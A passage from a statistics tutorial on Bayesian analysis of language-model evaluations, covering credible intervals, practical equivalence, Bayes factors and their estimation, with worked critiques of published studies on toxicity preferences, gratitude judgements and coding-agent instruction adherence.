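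The underestimate can be much larger. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), 12 language models each played 100 games in which they had to discover a hidden category, such as "animal", by proposing examples. The same variational software gave the intercept a posterior standard deviation of 0.066, and the paper reports its intervals without a similar warning. But the estimated standard deviation between language models is 0.553, so the average of 12 models drawn from such a distribution has a standard error of at least 0.553/√12, or 0.16. The intercept's interval should therefore be at least 2.4 times as wide if it is meant to describe language models in general.

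The study's main finding is more secure. Players that mostly tested examples they expected to fit their own guess won less often, with a coefficient of −4.15 and a standard deviation of 0.116. Even if the standard deviation were five times as large, the coefficient would be about seven standard deviations from zero. Still, MCMC would probably need only minutes for 1,200 games, so there is little reason to accept the approximation. For datasets as large as that of Pombal and colleagues, researchers could run both MCMC and variational Bayes on the same random subset of cases and compare the standard deviations to see how far to trust variational Bayes.

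## Reading credible intervals

Once the chains have converged, most researchers summarise the posterior draws for each coefficient with a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability, usually 95 percent. Many ranges hold 95 percent, and researchers commonly choose one in two ways. An equal-tailed interval leaves out the lowest 2.5 percent of the draws and the highest 2.5 percent, which is 100 draws at each end if there are 4,000. A highest-density interval is the narrowest range that holds 95 percent of the draws. The R package brms prints equal-tailed intervals, while Luettgau and colleagues report highest-density ones.

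Equal-tailed and highest-density intervals are identical when the posterior is symmetric with a single peak, but differ when it is skewed. For the model with no toxic answers among 200, a flat prior gave an equal-tailed interval from 0.01 to 1.8 percent and a highest-density interval from 0 to 1.5 percent. The equal-tailed interval cuts off the bottom 2.5 percent of the posterior, so it excludes a rate of zero even though zero fits these data best.

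Highest-density intervals have a different drawback because they depend on the scale used to compute them. Suppose the difference between two models in log-odds has a normal posterior with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95 percent highest-density interval runs from 0.01 to 1.19, which excludes zero. If the researcher converts the draws to odds ratios before computing the interval, it runs from 0.90 to 3.08, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The equal-tailed interval excludes the value for no difference on both scales, running from 1.01 to 3.28 for the odds ratio. Papers should therefore state the type of interval and the scale on which it was computed.

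### What the 95 percent refers to

Given the data, the prior and the regression model, a 95 percent credible interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the coefficient. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies. That figure is not the probability that the interval from any one study contains the true value, although many people read it that way.

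With plenty of data and a wide prior, a credible interval is usually almost the same as a confidence interval. With less data, the prior matters. In the value-guided conversations of the PRISM preference study, the toxicity coefficient for the highest score was 0.726, with a standard error of 0.675. The published prior is practically flat and gives a 95 percent credible interval of about −0.60 to 2.05. A Normal(0, 0.5) prior would give −0.53 to 1.04. Both intervals are correct for their priors, but a reader who considered a coefficient of 2 implausible before seeing the data should prefer the second.

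The 95 percent probability also depends on the regression being correctly specified. If the regression leaves out random slopes or treats competing responses as independent trials, the interval can be far too narrow, and readers cannot tell this from its width.

### Intervals that exclude or include zero

Many studies call an effect credible, reliable or significant if its 95 percent interval excludes zero. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used this rule on 17 language models and 192 versions of the false-belief test. In this test, one character puts an object somewhere, another moves it, and the model must say where the first believes it is. In half of the versions, the first character sees the move. Some questions mention the belief explicitly ("John thinks the book is in the ...") and others only imply it ("John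 goes to get the book from the ..."). In a Bayesian logistic regression, implicit questions lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.11, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.40. This interval is far from zero, and the estimate means that the odds are about a third as high as for explicit questions.

The paper explains the rule by noting that when a 95 percent credible interval excludes zero, at least 95 percent of the posterior lies on one side of zero. For an equal-tailed interval, the share is at least 97.5 percent, because only one of the two tails can reach past zero. An estimate 1.8 standard errors above zero has 96 percent of its posterior above zero, but its 95 percent interval still includes zero.

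Any such cutoff also separates results that are almost the same. An estimate 1.9 standard errors above zero fails the rule and one 2.0 standard errors above zero passes, although the probabilities of a positive effect are 97.1 and 97.7 percent. The brms documentation argues strongly against using arbitrary cutoffs to decide whether an effect exists.

A more serious mistake is to treat an interval that includes zero as evidence that there is no effect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested whether the disadvantage of implicit questions depends on model size. The coefficient was −0.01 per billion parameters, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.00, and they concluded that the disadvantage is equally strong across sizes. But the OLMo 2 models in their study range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Over that range, a coefficient of −0.03 adds up to −0.93, so the data are compatible both with no change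 and with a change nearly as large as the disadvantage itself. The paper also mentions another study, with more models, in which the disadvantage grew with size.

### Comparing two models

Two models' credible intervals can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero, so checking for overlap, as researchers often do, can miss real differences. Suppose model A scores 0.5 and model B 0.8, each with a standard error of 0.1. Their 95 percent intervals, 0.30 to 0.70 and 0.60 to 1.00, overlap. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. The difference of 0.3 is then 2.1 standard errors from zero, its 95 percent interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58, and the probability that B is better is 98 percent.

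The overlap rule is too strict because it adds the two margins of error, as if A's estimate were too low and B's too high, both by the full margin. For standard errors e₁ and e₂, the intervals separate only when the difference exceeds 1.96 × (e₁ + e₂). The interval for the difference excludes zero once the difference exceeds 1.96 × √(e₁² + e₂²). In the example, these thresholds are 0.39 and 0.28. When the two standard errors are equal, detecting the same difference with the overlap rule takes twice as much data.

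Estimates from the same regression are often correlated. If the models answered the same prompts, the shared difficulty of the prompts cancels out in the difference. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two estimates, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.14 to 0.06, so B's lead is 4.7 standard errors. With a correlation of −0.5, which can occur for the coefficients of two overlapping predictors, the standard error is 0.17 and the interval for the difference includes zero. Posterior draws already reflect the correlation, so the researcher can subtract A's value from B's within each draw and take the interval of the differences.

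Comparing two effects by whether each one's interval excludes zero is just as misleading as comparing the intervals themselves. In the PRISM preference study, Kyrychenko and colleagues report that more toxic responses were more likely to get the highest score in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones. The coefficients are 0.914 (standard error 0.392) and 0.225 (standard error 0.592). Their difference is 0.69, with a standard error of about 0.71 if the two estimates are independent, so there is little evidence that the association between toxicity and getting the highest score differs between the two types of conversation.

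Luettgau and colleagues give three rules for comparing two models by their credible intervals. If the intervals do not overlap, the models perform differently. If they overlap partly, the result is inconclusive. If the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, the models perform equivalently.

The first rule is safe for roughly normal posteriors, whatever their correlation, because the standard error of a difference cannot exceed the sum of the two standard errors. The team applied it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on coding questions (44 to 49 percent) and reasoning questions (83 to 85 percent), where any method would find a difference. The second rule is wrong in cases like A and B, where the intervals overlap but the difference is fairly clear.

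The third rule is the most misleading. Suppose model A, tested on a few prompts, has an estimated accuracy of 60 percent with an interval from 40 to 80, and model B, tested on many prompts, has 75 percent with an interval from 73 to 77. B's interval lies inside A's, so the models count as equivalent under the rule. But the interval for the difference runs from −5 to 35 points, and B could be far better. Collecting less data on A would widen its interval and make a verdict of equivalence more likely. Now suppose two models have intervals of 79 to 81 and 79.5 to 81.5 percent. By the rule this result is inconclusive, although the difference is almost certainly less than 2 points. The team presents the ability to support equivalence as an advantage over p-values. Bayesian methods do have that ability, but the overlap between two models' intervals is a poor test of equivalence.

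Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, also advise readers not to declare a winner when intervals overlap. For their own rankings of language models on mathematics problems, however, they use a better method: they divide the difference between two models' scores by √(e₁² + e₂²), where e₁ and e₂ are the scores' standard errors, and treat neighbouring models as tied if the result is below 1.645. At that value, the probability that the models are in the right order is 95 percent. With standard errors of 0.1, this method separates two models whose scores differ by 0.23, while the overlap rule requires a difference of 0.39. But the method compares only neighbours, so a chain of small gaps can give the same rank to two models that clearly differ.

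A simulation study shows how much data it takes to compare models of similar accuracy. Two simulated models had true accuracies of 60.8 and 62.1 percent on a 30-question test. After 80 runs per question, the better model scored higher in 83.7 percent of simulations. The difference reached 1.645 standard errors after about 199 runs per question and 1.96 after about 285. The two models' 95 percent intervals would stop overlapping only after about 570.

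### Practical equivalence

To show that two models are practically the same, a researcher must first decide how large a difference would matter. The range of smaller differences is called the region of practical equivalence, an idea associated with John Kruschke. The tutorial *Hypothesis testing* describes two ways to use this region, which are to compare it with the credible interval or to calculate the share of posterior draws that fall inside it.

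Suppose a company is choosing between two models and would pay for the more expensive one only if the refusal rates differ by at least 3 percentage points. The region of practical equivalence then runs from −3 to 3 points. The table shows four possible results:

| Difference in points | Standard error | 95% interval | Posterior inside the region | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −1.1 to 2.1 | 99.9% | practically equivalent |
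| 0.5 | 3.0 | −5.4 to 6.4 | 68% | undecided |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 99.4% | a real difference, but too small to matter |
| 5.0 | 0.8 | 3.4 to 6.6 | 0.6% | a difference that matters |

The first two intervals both include zero, but only the first of them supports buying the cheaper model. The third interval also supports buying it, even though it excludes zero. The company should choose the 3-point limit before it sees the results, because almost any two models can count as equivalent if the region is wide enough.

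After a logistic regression, it is best to convert each draw to rates before comparing them with the region, because the size of a log-odds difference in percentage points depends on the baseline rate. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, set their region at ±0.18 in log-odds, which they describe as roughly 5 points either way at a baseline of 40 percent. At a baseline of 95 percent, the same region covers about 1 point either way.

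One study tested whether written explanations of an energy forecast help a reader to assess it, using two language models as readers. In the first experiment, the models estimated how large the forecast's error was. They were right 39.2 percent of the time when they had an explanation and some technical data, and 35.8 percent of the time without either. The odds ratio was 1.25, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.69 to 2.18. Only 34.8 percent of the posterior lay inside the region of practical equivalence, well short of the 95 percent the study required to conclude equivalence. The experiment therefore establishes neither a benefit nor the absence of one, and the interval is wide enough to include a doubling of the odds of a correct answer.

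Even if the estimated effect had been exactly zero, putting 95 percent of the posterior inside the region would have required a standard error about a third as large, and so roughly ten times as much data. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that explanations do not improve accuracy on any of its five tasks. Its discussion says more accurately that the team detected no benefit. The clearest effect of the explanations was harmful. When the researchers corrupted the data behind a forecast, readers recognised the forecast as unreliable 30 percent of the time without an explanation and 15 percent of the time with one.

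### The gratitude study

People who receive help tend to be more grateful than their helpers expect. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, used most of these methods to study whether language models reproduce this gap.

The study used 24 everyday scenarios, such as sharing an umbrella with a classmate, each written in four versions, including one where the need was pressing and one where no help was needed. Forty-eight Chinese university students read all 96 texts, half of them from the recipient's side and half from the helper's. For each text, they rated the recipient's gratitude and need, the helper's willingness and the difficulty of helping on a scale from 1 to 5. Twelve models from six companies then rated the texts from both sides, with 30 runs per text, giving 69,120 answers. The team turned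 off extended reasoning, so the results describe models that answer immediately.

Students who took the recipient's perspective rated gratitude 4.16 on average, and those who took the helper's rated it 3.41. The regression estimated this perspective effect at 0.756, with a 95 percent highest-density interval from 0.422 to 1.087. The models' effects ranged from 0.047 for DeepSeek-Flash to 0.727 for Doubao-2.1-Pro. The models' ratings did vary with the situation. The difference in gratitude between pressing and unneeded help was between 1.159 and 1.825 points for the models, compared with 1.325 for the students.

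The team compared each model with the students by fitting a regression to both sets of ratings and calculating a credible interval for the difference between the two perspective effects. For 11 of the 12 models, the whole interval was below zero. The exception was Doubao-2.1-Pro, with a difference of −0.022 and an interval from −0.267 to 0.224. For GPT-5.4, the difference was −0.337, with an interval from −0.586 to −0.089. The GPT-5.4 estimate stayed between −0.292 and −0.345 across priors that differed fivefold in width. When the team refitted three of the regressions with an ordinal method, the three models stayed in the same order.

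The intervals for the differences between models and students may be too narrow. They extend about 0.25 on either side of the estimate, but the interval for the students alone extends 0.33, and a difference between two independent estimates can't be more certain than either one. Some of the error may cancel because students and models judged the same scenarios. However, the regression also estimates a single spread for how much students and model runs vary. Runs of one model resemble each other far more than people do, so the regression probably understates how much the students differ. With a margin of 0.33, the interval for GPT-5.4 would only just exclude zero. DeepSeek-Flash, with a difference of −0.685, would still be clearly below the students.

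Chen and colleagues also tested whether some models' perspective effects were too small to matter. They set the region of practical equivalence at half of the students' effect, or ±0.379 points. Four models' intervals lay entirely inside this region, Doubao-2.1-Pro's lay entirely above it, and the other seven crossed its upper limit. The students' effect is itself uncertain, so the region could also be set using the limits of its interval. Half of the lower limit gives ±0.211, which contains one model's interval, and half of the upper limit gives ±0.543, which contains seven. Chen and colleagues report all three counts and base no conclusion on them.

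The region was centred on zero, so it tests whether a model has hardly any perspective effect, not whether the model matches people. Testing for a match requires applying the region to the difference between the model and the students. The interval for Doubao-2.1-Pro would fit inside ±0.379 but not ±0.211, so even the one apparent match depends on how close a match has to be. This model also differed from the students in its ratings of willingness and difficulty.

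The study interprets some intervals that include zero more carefully than others. On average, each company's larger model had a perspective effect 0.186 points higher than its smaller one, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.367. The team calls this difference "not established" and worth testing on more models. The difference between models from Chinese and Western companies was −0.040, with an interval from −0.241 to 0.148. The paper concludes that the models were not ordered by country at all, but the data do not rule out a country difference as large as the one between larger and smaller models.

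Two further experiments tested whether the wording of the task explained the gap. Telling the models that they were Chinese university students raised their perspective effect by an average of 0.10 points, compared with an average shortfall of 0.44. Presenting the scenarios in English raised the effect for five of the six Chinese models tested this way. The team left the random slope for scenarios out of these regressions. It warns that this makes the intervals too narrow, so it relies on the direction and size of the changes instead.

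### The intervals in the PRISM preference study

Kyrychenko and colleagues describe their intervals as 95 percent credible intervals, but those in their tables are 90 percent intervals. For a roughly normal posterior, a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and a 90 percent interval extends 1.645. In analysis 1a, the toxicity estimate is 0.729 with a standard error of 0.285, so a 90 percent interval would run from 0.260 to 1.198 and a 95 percent interval from about 0.17 to 1.29. The published interval, 0.259 to 1.195, matches the 90 percent interval almost exactly.

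The cause is almost certainly a default in brms. Its function for testing hypotheses prints 95 percent intervals for two-sided tests and 90 percent intervals for one-sided tests, with a note to that effect under each table, and all of the tests in the PRISM preference study are one-sided. A 90 percent interval matches a one-sided test with a 95 percent threshold. A test of whether a coefficient is above zero allows 5 percent of the posterior below zero, and the lower limit of a 90 percent equal-tailed interval also has 5 percent of the posterior below it, so the test succeeds when the interval is entirely above zero. An older version of the output, quoted by a user in *What are the meanings of CI.Lower and CI.Upper in brms directional*, made it clearer that the test was one-sided by printing a range from 0.35 to infinity.

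The default interval for one-sided tests confuses other users too. In *Why does hypothesis return different CIs than summary?*, a forum user shows a coefficient of 0.91 with an interval from 0.49 to 1.33 in the regression summary and from 0.56 to 1.26 in the one-sided test. The textbook chapter *13.6 Testing hypotheses* describes the limits from a one-sided test as "95% by default", directly below the printed note that gives the level as 90 percent.

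In the PRISM preference study, the correct 95 percent intervals are about 19 percent wider than the published ones. Two results change as a consequence:

| Difference in preference | Estimate | Published interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity, users who want AI to reflect their values versus others | 0.235 | 0.008 to 0.465 | −0.04 to 0.51 |
| Reasoning and nuance, men versus others | 0.134 | 0.015 to 0.255 | −0.01 to 0.28 |

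Both published intervals exclude zero, but both corrected intervals include it. The main findings stay the same because the paper's threshold for significance applies to the evidence ratio, not the interval, and neither result passed it.

The wider intervals matter more for claims that groups agree. The paper concludes that people of different ages, genders, ethnicities and views on AI values largely agree in how much they like affinity, compassion and respect. For compassion, the estimated difference between users under and over 45 is 0.136, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.04 to 0.31. That range is wide compared with the coefficient for compassion across all users, which is only 0.176. The two age groups may therefore have the same preference, or younger users may value compassion much more than older ones.

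## Bayes factors for an effect against no effect

A credible interval gives the plausible sizes of an effect, but not the probability that there is no effect. The regressions so far have used continuous priors for the coefficients, so the probability of any single value, including exactly zero, is zero both before and after the data. To test the point null, the hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero, a researcher has to compare a regression that contains the effect with one that leaves it out. The Bayes factor for this comparison is the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. BF10 is the Bayes factor for an effect (H1) against the point null (H0), and BF01 is its inverse.

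### Averaging the likelihood over the prior

The point null gives the data a definite probability because it fixes the effect at one value. H1 allows many values, so its probability for the data is an average over all of them, weighted by the prior. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood:

BF10 = p(data | H1) / p(data | H0), with p(data | H1) = ∫ p(data | β) p(β) dβ

For the model that refused 6 of 20 requests, suppose H0 is that it refuses exactly half of all requests. The probability of 6 refusals under H0 is 3.7 percent. Under H1 with a flat prior on the refusal rate, every count from 0 to 20 is equally probable, so the probability of 6 refusals is 1/21, or 4.8 percent. BF10 is therefore 4.8/3.7, or about 1.3, which is hardly any evidence for H1. The data are about five times as probable under the observed rate of 30 percent as under 50 percent, but BF10 is much smaller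 than five because the flat prior also gives weight to rates such as 80 and 90 percent, under which 6 refusals are very improbable.

Now suppose the researcher had expected a rate between 20 and 50 percent, with all values in that range equally plausible. The average likelihood is then 13.5 percent and BF10 is 3.7. Only the prior differs from the previous calculation.

### From prior odds to posterior odds

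To find out how probable an effect is after the data, a researcher multiplies the Bayes factor by the prior odds:

posterior odds = BF10 × prior odds

If H1 and H0 are equally probable beforehand, a Bayes factor of 6 gives H1 odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 86 percent. *Feeling the future*, a meta-analysis of experiments on whether people can sense random future events, gives the example of a mild sceptic who puts the probability of an effect at 20 percent. A Bayes factor of 3 raises this person's odds from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43 percent, so the sceptic still favours the null.

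A large Bayes factor may not make an implausible hypothesis probable. Suppose a researcher tests trivial changes to a prompt, such as an extra space, and expects about one in a thousand to affect accuracy. The prior odds that any one change has an effect are about 1 to 1,000. A BF10 of 100 raises those odds to about 1 to 10, so the change probably has no effect.

### Labels for the size of a Bayes factor

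Several scales translate Bayes factors into words. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed the first, with boundaries at about 3.2, 10, 32 and 100. Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery published another in 1995, with boundaries at 3, 20 and 150. Many psychologists now use a version with boundaries at 3, 10, 30 and 100. The same number can have quite different names:

| BF10 | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Version with 3, 10, 30 and 100 |
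|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | bare mention | bare mention | anecdotal |
| 5 | substantial | positive | moderate |
| 15 | strong | positive | strong |
| 50 | very strong | strong | very strong |
| 120 | decisive | strong | extreme |
| 200 | decisive | very strong | extreme |

Kyrychenko and colleagues use a threshold of 100 for what they call "definitive (or extreme)" evidence, citing *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior* (Stefan, Gronau and colleagues, 2019). The tutorial labels values above 100 "extreme" and describes the scheme as a rough heuristic. It takes its labels from a 2013 textbook by Lee and Wagenmakers, who had adjusted those of Jeffreys. "Definitive" is closer to Jeffreys's original term, "decisive". Other papers credit the adjusted labels to Jeffreys himself, which may explain why the two sets of terms were mixed.

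### The Savage-Dickey density ratio

For a regression with thousands of random effects, nobody can calculate the marginal likelihood exactly. The Savage-Dickey method avoids calculating it when H0 is the same model as H1 with one coefficient fixed at zero. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density at zero is the likelihood at zero times the prior density at zero, divided by the marginal likelihood of H1. Dividing both sides by the prior density gives:

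BF01 = posterior density at zero / prior density at zero

The data support the null if they make zero more plausible than it was before. In the refusal example, the null value is a rate of 0.5. The flat prior has a density of 1 at that value, and the posterior, Beta(7, 15), has a density of 0.776. The formula therefore gives a BF01 of 0.776, and its inverse is 1.3, as before.

The researcher fits only the regression that includes the effect. They then estimate the height of the posterior at zero from the draws, usually by smoothing them into a curve, and divide it by the height of the prior at zero. The prior must be a proper distribution, because a flat prior over all numbers has no definite height. In brms, coefficients have such a flat prior by default. The method also assumes that the other parameters have the same priors under both hypotheses.

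The method works badly when the posterior is far from zero, because few draws land near zero. For toxicity in analysis 1a of the PRISM preference study, only about 21 of 4,000 draws would fall within 0.05 of zero, which makes the posterior's estimated height there uncertain by about a fifth. For reasoning and nuance, which is more than 11 standard errors from zero, no draws would fall near zero. The software then has to extrapolate the curve's height to a region without draws. The resulting Bayes factor will correctly favour an effect, but its size means little.

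### Bridge sampling

Bridge sampling estimates the marginal likelihood of each model separately, so it can also compare models when neither is a special case of the other. Its inputs are the posterior draws of all parameters, random effects included, and a function q(θ) that returns the likelihood times the prior for any set of parameter values θ. The steps are:

1. Fit a simple distribution g(θ), such as a multivariate normal, to half of the posterior draws.
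2. Take new draws from g.
3. Calculate q and g both for the new draws and for the other half of the posterior draws.
4. Combine them to estimate the marginal likelihood:

p(data) = (average of h × q over the draws from g) / (average of h × g over the posterior draws)

The "bridge" function h gives most weight to regions where both distributions have draws. The best choice of h depends on the marginal likelihood, so the program starts with a guess and repeats step 4 until the estimate stops changing. The researcher does this for both models and divides one result by the other.

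The method fails if g and the posterior overlap too little or there are too few draws. It needs many more draws than estimating a coefficient does. The PRISM preference regressions would be a hard case because each has more than 9,000 deviations to average over.

Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, measured how much a Bayes factor varies because of the random draws alone. They simulated one small dataset with a clear effect, about nine standard errors from zero, and computed its Bayes factor 100 times with new draws. With 10,000 iterations per chain, bridge sampling gave quite stable values. With 2,000, the default in brms, these values varied more, and the Savage-Dickey values varied widely. When they set the effect in the data to zero, the Savage-Dickey method became stable too, because the posterior draws now lay near zero,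 where the method estimates the posterior density. They recommend computing every Bayes factor at least twice.

### Testing whether the Bayes factors are right

A Bayes factor can be stable but wrong, so Schad and colleagues used simulation-based calibration to check for errors. They picked H0 or H1 at random with equal probability, drew parameters from the priors, simulated data for 15 people and computed the posterior probability of H1. If the method is correct, this posterior probability should average 50 percent over many repetitions, the same as the prior probability.

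In 500 simulations with bridge sampling, the average was 49.9 percent. It rose to 58.6 percent when the team left the random slopes out of the fitted regressions, even though the effect in the data varied from person to person. The Savage-Dickey method also gave 58.6 percent. Both programs computed the Bayes factor correctly but for the wrong regression, so they overstated the evidence for an effect, as in Oberauer's simulations.

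The same simulations show that a small experiment may reveal little. With the correct regression, BF10 never exceeded 10 when the null was true. But it also stayed below 10 in 52 percent of the simulations with a real effect, and it fell below 1/10 in only 13 percent of those without one.

A later study, *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?* (Schad and Modrák, 2024), tested bridge sampling on three experimental designs that are common in psychology. The program's warning that its estimate might be more variable than usual appeared in 20 percent of the simulations for the first design, 3 percent for the second and 37 percent for the third. The Bayes factors were largely accurate when there was no warning, but when there was one, they were so noisy that they gave almost no information about which hypothesis had produced the data. R-hat and the number of divergences were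 acceptable in nearly all of these fits, so the usual checks of the chains would not have revealed the problem. Using four times as many iterations barely helped, lowering the share of simulations with a warning from 37 to 32.5 percent for one test.

Many of the problematic datasets in the first design had a spread between groups close to zero, which also causes trouble for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Schad and Modrák suggest then rewriting the model or using another method, such as a region of practical equivalence. All three designs had continuous outcomes, so anyone who wants a Bayes factor from a logistic regression should run a similar simulation first.

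### The toxicity coefficient against a point null

For a coefficient with a roughly normal likelihood, a researcher can calculate BF10 by hand. If the estimate is b, its standard error is e, z is b/e and the prior under H1 is Normal(0, s), then:

BF10 = e/√(s² + e²) × exp(z²/2 × s²/(s² + e²))

The exponential grows as the estimate moves away from zero. The first factor penalizes spreading the prior over many possible effects, and the penalty increases with s.

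In analysis 1a, the toxicity coefficient across all conversations was 0.729 with a standard error of 0.285, so z is 2.56. These are the results for five priors, including the standard deviation of 10⁶ that Kyrychenko and colleagues used:

| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean | BF10 | Probability of an effect, if 50% beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 5.85 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 5.65 | 85% |
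| 2.5 | 0.72 | 2.86 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 10⁶ | 0.73 | 0.0000075 | 0.00075% |

With a reasonable prior, the Bayes factor is about 6 in favour of an association between toxicity and the highest score, which is moderate evidence on the scale with boundaries at 3, 10, 30 and 100. With the published prior, the same data give a Bayes factor of about 133,000 in favour of the null. The estimate is almost the same in the last three rows, so the extreme published prior is harmless for estimating the coefficient but determines the result of a test against zero.

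No prior could make this coefficient "very strong" evidence on any of the three scales. BF10 averages the likelihood over the prior under H1 and divides it by the likelihood under the null, so it can't exceed the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting effect, 0.729. That effect makes the data exp(z²/2), or about 26, times as probable as the null does. BF10 would reach 26 only if the prior under H1 put all its weight on 0.729. Among normal priors centred on zero, the one with a standard deviation of 0.67 gives the largest BF10, 6.2.

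With a directional prior that allows only positive effects under H1 (half-normal, scale 1), BF10 rises to about 11. But the paper describes the positive association as surprising, so a researcher is unlikely to have chosen this prior before seeing the result. The BF of 142 in the published table measures evidence for the direction of the effect rather than whether there is one.

To reach a BF10 of 100 against the point null, a coefficient must be more than three standard errors from zero, whatever the prior. Reasoning and nuance both have a BF10 above 10²⁷ with a prior standard deviation of 1 and above 10²¹ with the published prior, provided the responses can be treated as separate trials, as they are in the regression. The width of the prior matters most for coefficients like toxicity, which lie two or three standard errors from zero.

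### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

A coefficient 2.56 standard errors from zero has a p-value of about 0.01, which is usually counted as evidence against the null in significance testing. Yet the Bayes factor in the last row of the table is overwhelming evidence for the null. Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox.

The conflict arises because the p-value depends only on the null's predictions, while the Bayes factor compares them with H1's. An estimate of 0.729 is fairly improbable if the true effect is zero. But it is far more improbable under H1, where a standard deviation of 10⁶ implies that effects typically have sizes in the hundreds of thousands.

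The paradox can also arise with a sensible prior if the dataset is very large. Keep the prior at Normal(0, 1) and suppose that z is always 2.56:

| Standard error | Estimate | BF10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.285 | 0.73 | 5.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.26 |
| 0.001 | 0.0026 | 0.026 |

All three results have the same p-value, but the third favours the null by 38 to 1, because an effect drawn from Normal(0, 1) would hardly ever be as close to zero as 0.0026. This can happen in tests of language models because extra responses are easy to generate. With hundreds of thousands of responses, a tiny difference may be statistically significant and still be evidence for no difference.

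Reading experiments show the same pattern in real data. People tend to read the ungrammatical "are" faster in "The key to the cabinets are in the kitchen" than in the same sentence with "cabinet". Schad and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets on this effect, which is only a few percent of the reading time. With a prior standard deviation of 0.4, which allows reading times to differ by a factor of two, nine of the ten datasets gave a BF10 below 1/3, including two below 1/10. Yet all ten estimates were in the same direction, and the pooled data gave a BF10 above 100 in favour of the effect. The single studies were evidence against a large effect, but a reader who saw only their Bayes factors could easily have taken them as evidence against any effect.

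### Instructions for a coding agent

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used Bayes factors to support two null results about language models. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code start each session by reading a configuration file, which describes the project's conventions in text. Developers worry that the agent will overlook instructions if the file is long or if another file contradicts it. McMillan added a simple rule to the file telling the agent to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment, then used a program to check whether the agent did so.

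The main comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 50 sessions for each version of the files. Without a configuration file, the agent never wrote the comment in 524 functions. It complied in 60.0 percent of functions with a 25-line file, 65.2 percent with 100 lines, 67.7 percent with 250 lines and 64.0 percent with 500 lines. Compliance was 64.1 percent when a second file contained a contradictory instruction and 63.7 percent without the contradiction.

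McMillan fitted Bayesian logistic regressions with random intercepts for session and coding task, and calculated Bayes factors with the Savage-Dickey method. BF10 was 0.096 for file size and 0.053 for the contradiction, so the data were about 10 and 19 times as probable under the null as under the alternative, respectively. For the position of the rule and the number of files, McMillan reports no Bayes factors and claims only a failure to find an effect, which many papers don't distinguish from evidence of no effect.

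The study also repeated the calculation with prior standard deviations of 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 5. BF10 ranged from 0.197 to 0.019 for size and from 0.221 to 0.023 for the contradiction, always below 1/3. The paper concludes that the support for the null is robust and that wider priors make it "strong" or "extreme". On the usual scale, the lowest values, 1/53 and 1/43, are "very strong", not "extreme".

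But the apparent increase in evidence comes from the wider priors, not from the data. When z is close to zero, the formula for BF10 reduces to roughly e/s, so a prior ten times as wide makes the Bayes factor about ten times as small, and the two ranges fit this pattern almost exactly. With the same sessions and a prior standard deviation of about 11, both results would have fallen below 1/100 and counted as "extreme".

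The sweep should have included narrower priors. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.1 in log-odds for the contradiction, so the data can't exclude a change of 4 percentage points in either direction. The default prior for this effect was roughly Normal(0, 2), which gives a probability of 32 percent to effects that multiply or divide the odds by more than seven. A Normal(0, 0.1) prior, under which changes of around 2 points are typical, would give a BF10 of about 0.7, or practically no evidence. The study therefore provides good evidence against a large effect from a contradiction of this kind, but hardly any against a small one. The Bayes factor for file size is also limited because it tests a straight-line trend, while the observed rates rose up to 250 lines and then fell.

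At the other extreme, compliance declined as the agent wrote more functions in a session. The coefficient was −0.058 per function, almost 15 standard errors from zero, and the paper calls the Bayes factor "effectively infinite". No posterior draw came near zero, so the Savage-Dickey method could not produce a usable estimate. The normal approximation gives an upper limit on the Bayes factor of around 10⁴⁷.

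That figure depends on the assumption that the decline is the same for every coding task. McMillan, who presents the decline as an exploratory finding, also estimated it separately for the three tasks that required many functions and got coefficients of 0.005, −0.046 and −0.185. If these tasks are treated as a sample of coding tasks in general, their average is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, and no prior could raise BF10 above about 2.4. The decline is real for two of the tasks, but three tasks are too few to show that it is typical.

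### Basing the prior on expected effects

Because the prior matters so much, researchers disagree about how to choose it. Stefan and colleagues write that "objective" Bayesians prefer default priors that do not depend on one person's understanding of a theory, while "subjective" Bayesians reply that every analysis involves judgement and that a default may represent the theory badly. Common defaults apply to differences measured in standard deviations, so they don't carry over directly to log-odds.

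*Bayes factors for logistic (mixed effect) models* (2024) proposes a simple prior for yes-or-no outcomes, a half-normal whose scale is half the largest effect that a theory could plausibly produce. Suppose a language model answers questions with two options, half of them with a new prompt, and its average log-odds of a correct answer are 0.85 (70 percent). At most, the prompt could account for everything the model achieves beyond guessing. The log-odds would then be 0 without the prompt (50 percent) and 1.7 with it (85 percent). The largest plausible effect is therefore 1.7, and the scale of the prior is 0.85, the same as the regression's intercept. The researcher then enters the estimate and its standard error into a calculation like the one for toxicity.

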